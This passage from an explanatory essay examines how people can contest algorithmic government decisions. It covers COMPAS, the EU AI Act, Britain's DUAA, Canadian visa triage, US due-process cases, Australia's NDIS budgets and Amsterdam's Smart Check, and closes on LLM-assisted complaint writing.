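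To find out whether judges were right to give less weight to a defendant's statement about having a job, researchers would check whether released defendants with jobs come to court more often than those without jobs who have the same score. They could also compare judges who see scores with judges who don't. If the judges with scores jail fewer people, and no more defendants miss court or reoffend, the scores have improved their decisions overall.

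A trial would be safer if it assigned scores to whole courts rather than single cases, because a judge who sees scores in half his cases may start to think differently about the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who responded to scores in different ways, and found that a trial's design can distort its estimate of a score's effect.

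## Oversight: which procedures let an affected person change the outcome?

Glenn Rodriguez persuaded a prison official that one answer behind his COMPAS score was wrong, but his score was unchanged when he went back to the parole board. This review fell short of contestation, a challenge by the affected person that can change the decision, the data or the system.

### Four tests

A procedure allows contestation if it passes four tests:

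1. The person's account can enter the file, in their own words and with any documents they have.
2. The account reaches someone who has the authority to change the result and the time to check it.
3. All this happens before the harm.
4. If the person is right, someone corrects the data or the system as well as the decision.

Dana, the benefit claimant with the late café payment, could fail to get justice at any of these points. The online form might have no space for her explanation. A clerk might believe her but have no power to remove the flag. A tribunal might rule for her in November, months after she fell behind on her rent. Or the agency might cancel her debt and keep the matching rule, which will flag the next person whose employer pays late.

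The table compares how six procedures usually perform. Good rules and enough staff can improve any of them.

| Procedure | Does the person's account enter the file? | Authority and time? | Before the harm? | Data or system corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of the output | Only if the reviewer has to ask for it | Often too little time | Possible | Seldom |
| Right to an explanation | No | No | Usually not | No |
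| Hearing before a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom beyond the one case |
| Agency duty to corroborate a flag | Not necessarily | Yes, with enough staff | Yes | Only if someone records the errors |
| Independent appeal | Yes | Yes | Only if payments continue meanwhile | Only if rulings bind the agency in other cases |
| A part in the system's design | General views, not individual cases | Depends on the agency | Yes | Yes, if the agency acts on them |

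### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Most rules for government algorithms depend on a human reviewer. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's output, or that human involvement be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can recognize and correct bad outputs, but Green argues that research gives little support for this. The experiments on deference are more mixed. Greek teachers left much of the error in a wrong grade uncorrected, while child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught some faulty scores.

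Lack of time is part of the problem. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (reproduced in Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Green also objects to policies that give people a right to request a review, because the person has to notice the mistake and ask for help after it has already hurt them.

Green's other main argument is that human oversight can legitimize a flawed tool, which would matter even if reviewers were fairly good. An agency that can't show its tool is accurate or fair can reply that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the output then takes the blame, rather than the managers who bought the tool or the company that sold it. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a score with secret weights partly because a judge would still choose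 the sentence.

Supporters of human review can answer that a flawed tool is usually better with a reviewer than without one. Green's argument therefore depends on what the agency would have done if it could not promise a review. It might have dropped a controversial tool like COMPAS. But an agency that needs to cut staff might automate anyway, leaving its claimants without a reviewer.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for a given kind of decision and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public could then review the justification and reject it. Under this rule, HMRC would have had to test whether temporary staff could handle its travel flags before it suspended thousands of families' Child Benefit. The rule would also delay useful tools, such as the child-protection score that seems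 to have reduced injuries in Colorado.

### What European law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as "high-risk", including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and those that lenders use to score borrowers. Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, requires makers to design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. If a system identifies someone from their face or other physical features, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

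Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs could help someone trace a mistake, but a person who learns of a debt years later, as many Robodebt recipients did, might find the logs no longer exist.

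These duties help give reviewers authority and time, but neither article requires the overseer to contact the affected person or read what they have sent. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law makes a system's provider responsible for raising awareness of automation bias, and so neglects the design and working conditions that cause it. An official who knows about the bias may still lack the time to check a person's account by phoning an employer.

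Article 86 gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not entitle them to a different decision or a reviewer. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on automated decision-making, expects it to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar right, which the EU Court of Justice has strengthened in its credit rulings. An explanation can still be useful. If Rodriguez had known how much question 19 affected his score, he would not have needed to collect other prisoners' results.

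The AI Omnibus, a regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. The right to an explanation is therefore formally in force before the duties on human oversight.

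But few people may be able to use that right yet. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, makers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A lender with an older system could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR might still require one. None of these rights would help Dana, because a simple payroll match generally does not count as AI under the Commission's guidelines.

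### Britain's new safeguards

British law used to forbid computers from making most significant decisions alone. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now generally allows such decisions, subject to safeguards. According to the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, organizations must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations and challenge the result, and have a person intervene if they ask. The police can set these safeguards aside for reasons such as national security, as long as a person properly reconsiders the decision soon afterwards.

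These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says organizations also had to have a complaints procedure from 19 June.

The safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so an agency has an incentive to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer does little. This is close to what Green feared. HMRC said its staff, not software, had decided to suspend Child Benefit payments. If their involvement was meaningful, a parent in the same position today could not rely on these safeguards. It is debatable whether a temporary worker who suspends everyone on a list is meaningfully involved, and the ICO began consulting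 on new guidance in March 2026.

These safeguards let the person give their account, but they don't require the agency to wait for an answer before it acts. A separate right to correct inaccurate personal data may help if the underlying record is wrong. Neither the safeguards nor that right necessarily changes a rule that draws the wrong conclusion from accurate records.

### Canada's visa triage

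Canada has had unusually detailed rules on automated government decisions for several years. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the government's published assessment of one system with what applicants said online. The system sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and can decide that a simple application meets the eligibility rules. Only officers can refuse an application, and they see neither the sorting rules nor the software's analysis.

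Hiding the analysis from officers is a sensible protection because they can't defer to a score they never see. It is imperfect, though, because an officer asked to decide whether someone is eligible may guess that the software did not approve the application. Outside experts who reviewed the model praised it as simple and well documented, but suggested trying more complex ones. The government kept its decision tree, a type of model that people can read step by step.

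Applicants saw little of this. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. In one, a man's friend wrote that he had been refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover. He had reported having C$1,500 for his time in Canada, and the refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. According to the friend, he had more money for the whole journey but thought the form asked only about the layover. An officer could have cleared this up with one question. Other posters guessed at how large a bank balance was enough, or whether a US visa would help.

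Waiting also caused harm that the official assessment hardly considered. The assessment rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One applicant reported that the expected processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused visas worried that they would not be with her when she gave birth. Automatic approval speeds up the simplest applications, while people with complicated ones still wait.

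The posts are weak evidence against the software. Reddit users are not typical applicants, and only about 5% of the posts fell into groups specifically about visitor visas. Officers made the refusals, so the man with the layover might have received the same refusal letter without any triage. His problem was that no one told him what was missing while he could still supply it, and neither a readable model nor a human decision-maker fixed that. A letter that said what was missing and gave him two weeks to reply would have helped him more.

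### Hearings before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution required New York City to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits. The city had let recipients object in writing beforehand, but gave them a hearing only afterwards. The Court reasoned that eligible people could lose the means to live while waiting to prove their eligibility.

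The recipient had to receive notice of the reasons, speak in person and be able to question hostile witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial and rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. Many recipients could not write well, and the Court noted that someone who speaks can adjust their argument to what the official seems to think important. When a dispute was over whether to believe someone, the Court called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision". Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that agencies would respond by investigating people longer before paying them.

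Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without such a hearing. It weighed three things: how much the person stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the safeguard would cost the government. As a rough formula, a safeguard is worth requiring when

Δ*p* × *H* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of wrongly stopping someone's benefit, *H* is the harm of doing so, and *C* is the cost per case. Courts do not calculate this literally, but the formula shows why accuracy matters. If an agency's flags are almost always right, a hearing can prevent few mistakes.

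The Court thought *H* was smaller than in *Goldberg* because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. It thought Δ*p* was smaller too, because these decisions relied mostly on medical reports, which it called "routine, standard, and unbiased", and so depended less on the claimant's credibility. This is an unusually clear example of an institution hearing less from a person because its other evidence has a reputation for objectivity. The reasoning is sound if doctors can measure the disability, but much weaker for conditions such as chronic pain.

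The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. By one measure, claimants won 58.6% of appeals that reached a hearing, but by another, the government reversed only 3.3% of all its decisions to stop benefits. As with British disability appeals, neither figure gives the true error rate.

The Court accepted that claimants could wait more than a year for a final decision. According to the dissent, George Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture after his benefits stopped. But the agency had given Eldridge its tentative reasons and a chance to answer in writing before it stopped paying him. The British parents in HMRC's first rollout did not get that notice and chance to respond before their payments stopped.

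### What it costs to ask first

To put the same trade-off in pounds, suppose an agency flags 1,000 people who each receive £26 a week, about the rate of Child Benefit for a first child in 2025, and 620 of the flags are wrong. If the agency stops everyone's payments and takes six weeks to resolve the cases, it withholds £96,720 from eligible people (620 × 6 × £26). If it keeps paying everyone for four weeks while it asks for their side, it overpays the 380 correctly flagged people by £39,520 (380 × 4 × £26).

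The better choice depends on the share of flags that are wrong, *w*. If a pound withheld from an eligible person is as bad as a pound overpaid to an ineligible one, the costs are equal when 6*w* = 4(1 − *w*), or *w* = 40%, and asking first is better above that level. In HMRC's pilot, where staff checked payroll records before opening enquiries, about 39% of the people investigated were eligible, so the two approaches would have cost nearly the same. The first rollout did not include that check, and about 59% of the people flagged were eligible.

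A withheld pound can reasonably count for more than an overpaid one, because a family may need it for food, while the agency can try to recover an overpayment later. If the withheld pound counts double, asking first is better whenever more than 25% of flags are wrong.

So far everyone has replied. Now suppose that some eligible people miss the deadline and never reply, and that the agency pays them nothing for the rest of the year. The table shows how much money eligible people lose over 52 weeks:

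| Eligible people who never reply | Stop payment first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £96,720 | £0 |
| 5% (31 people) | £133,796 | £38,688 |
| 10% (62 people) | £170,872 | £77,376 |
| 20% (124 people) | £245,024 | £154,752 |

Asking first saves eligible people more than £90,000 in every row, but it does little for those who don't reply. If one in eight eligible people doesn't reply, the group loses £96,720 even when the agency asks first, as much as it would lose if the agency stopped payments first and everyone replied. Each of these people the agency reaches before the deadline keeps £1,248 over the year, far more than a second letter or a phone call costs.

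False denials can also be expensive. If 76 of the 380 ineligible people (20%) use them to get another 48 weeks of payments, the agency loses £94,848, more than twice the cost of asking first. But this could happen whether the agency asks first or stops payments first, because either way it has to decide which replies to believe. The remedy is to check the replies, and stopping payments first does not help with that.

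### Making the agency check its own flag

An agency can also check whether a flag is correct before acting on it. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids US agencies to cut someone's federal benefits based on a computer match alone. The agency must independently confirm how much money was involved, whether the person had access to it, and when. It must then tell the person what it found and give them 30 days to dispute it, unless the program sets a different period. Agencies can skip the independent check for some data on benefit payments if they are highly confident that the data is accurate.

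A similar rule in Australia would have stopped Robodebt's averaging. HMRC adopted something like it when it restarted its Child Benefit program, checking payroll records before sending any letter. The duty means the agency has to spend money on evidence before it can save any by refusing to pay.

Police forces can adopt the same principle. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a watch theft after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a security video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. They also may not show a witness the matched photograph in a lineup without other evidence and treat the witness's choice as confirmation. A resemblance that misleads the software can also mislead the witness, so corroboration has to come from a source that the match did not influence, such as phone location data.

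Corroboration works best as a first step that removes the easy mistakes and leaves staff more time for disputes that need a conversation. It can't replace the person's reply. A payroll check won't clear a self-employed parent, for example, and an official can't ring a café that has closed.

### Appeals and Australia's disability budgets

An independent appeal puts the person's account before someone with the authority to change the decision. But tribunal members in Australia set aside Robodebt debts one at a time while the department went on averaging other people's income. Under the country's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, a tribunal might believe someone completely and still be unable to give them what they need.

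NDIS staff have traditionally decided which supports were "reasonable and necessary" for each person. On appeal, a tribunal could hear evidence and decide, for instance, that someone needed 20 hours of help a week instead of 12. A 2024 law, the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Getting the NDIS Back on Track No. 1) Act, created a different kind of plan. An assessor reports on the person's needs, and the agency converts the report into a total budget using a method the minister sets in a legal instrument. In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to change them. It also reported that the tribunal could no longer alter a budget, only send the person back for another assessment.

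The 2024 Act makes much of that report plausible. Australian tribunals normally have the same powers as the official whose decision they review. If the law obliges the official to apply a formula, the tribunal can't simply replace it with a more generous one. Its options then depend on where the mistake lies. Suppose a man needs help to turn over in bed at night. A new assessment could raise his budget if the assessor left this out, but it will produce the same budget if the assessor recorded it and the formula allows too little for night care.

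*Human v Algorithm* (Weisenberger, 2026) argues that taking people out of the process will damage lives, and draws on interviews with plan managers, who handle NDIS participants' funding. They know the scheme well but have a stake in it, because the government said in July 2026 that it intended to use a commissioned panel of plan managers. Supporters of a formula can fairly reply that two people with similar needs should not get very different budgets because one had a sympathetic planner or a better lawyer. A formula can deliver that consistency even if the law lets a tribunal depart from it in unusual cases.

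Courts can sometimes order changes to the formula behind a decision. Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and several of them sued in 2012 after the state cut their funding. In 2016 a federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the budget tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process and ordered the state to fix it. The order covered everyone whose budget the tool set, but getting it took a class action and four years of litigation.

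Hardalupas (2024) argues in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* that people must be able to contest the categories behind a system as well as its output, because institutions can become stuck with fixed categories that their systems depend on. Hardalupas calls this epistemic calcification. One of the paper's examples is long COVID, which patients had to document themselves because their lasting symptoms did not fit what doctors expected. If a disability assessment has no way to record exhaustion that comes and goes, truthful answers will produce too small a budget, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal why.

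### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The best time to contest the categories is before an agency starts using them. Amsterdam tried to allow this with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which to investigate for possible errors or fraud. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the city wanted to show that such a tool could be fair. It left out nationality and gender, tested the model for bias, and consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits.

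The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, an early version had wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, and the developers had adjusted the training data to correct this. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did not outperform caseworkers. The city abandoned it in November 2023.

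Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the tool on a small scale and accepting a bad result. But the test had more influence than the people the tool would have judged. The council could put its objections to the city but could not stop the pilot. It disagreed with the city about whether to use a model to look for suspicious applicants at all, which a bias test can't measure. Under Green's proposal, the city would have had to settle that question in public before trying the model on anyone.

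Giving such a council a veto would also have problems. Its members represent people on benefits, but other residents also pay for mistakes. Ending the pilot left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and claimants who suffer from a caseworker's prejudice might be better off with a good model. A city could instead require its officials to answer the council's objections in writing and publish the answers before a vote.

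### Who gets to use the procedure

Hearings and appeals are slow, and adding more of them can lengthen everyone's wait. They also mainly help people confident enough to use them. Procedures that start automatically, such as a payroll check, do not require that confidence.

Language models could make written challenges easier. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025), estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially edited about 18% of the text in American consumers' financial complaints. The share was slightly higher in areas with less education (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). This suggests that people who find official letters hard to write are using the models, though it doesn't show which residents used them.

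Help from a language model seems to make a complaint more likely to succeed. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin, found that companies were more likely to offer relief when a complaint to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau appeared to come from a language model. People who use these tools might also have had stronger cases, so the researchers ran experiments in which participants read complaints with or without ChatGPT's edits. Participants were more willing to offer compensation when the complaint had been edited.

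If better wording wins more compensation, either readers used to undervalue clumsy but truthful complaints or they now overvalue polished ones. These results don't show which, because nobody checked which complaints were true. Models can also add details the person never mentioned or cite court cases that don't exist, and an official who finds one invention may disbelieve the rest. An office that receives twice as many letters may read each one less carefully.

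As good writing becomes easier to produce, it will be weaker evidence of a good case, and officials will have more reason to look for facts they can check. An assistant that asks Dana who else worked at the café in January may help her more than one that improves her prose, because the official can call a former colleague.
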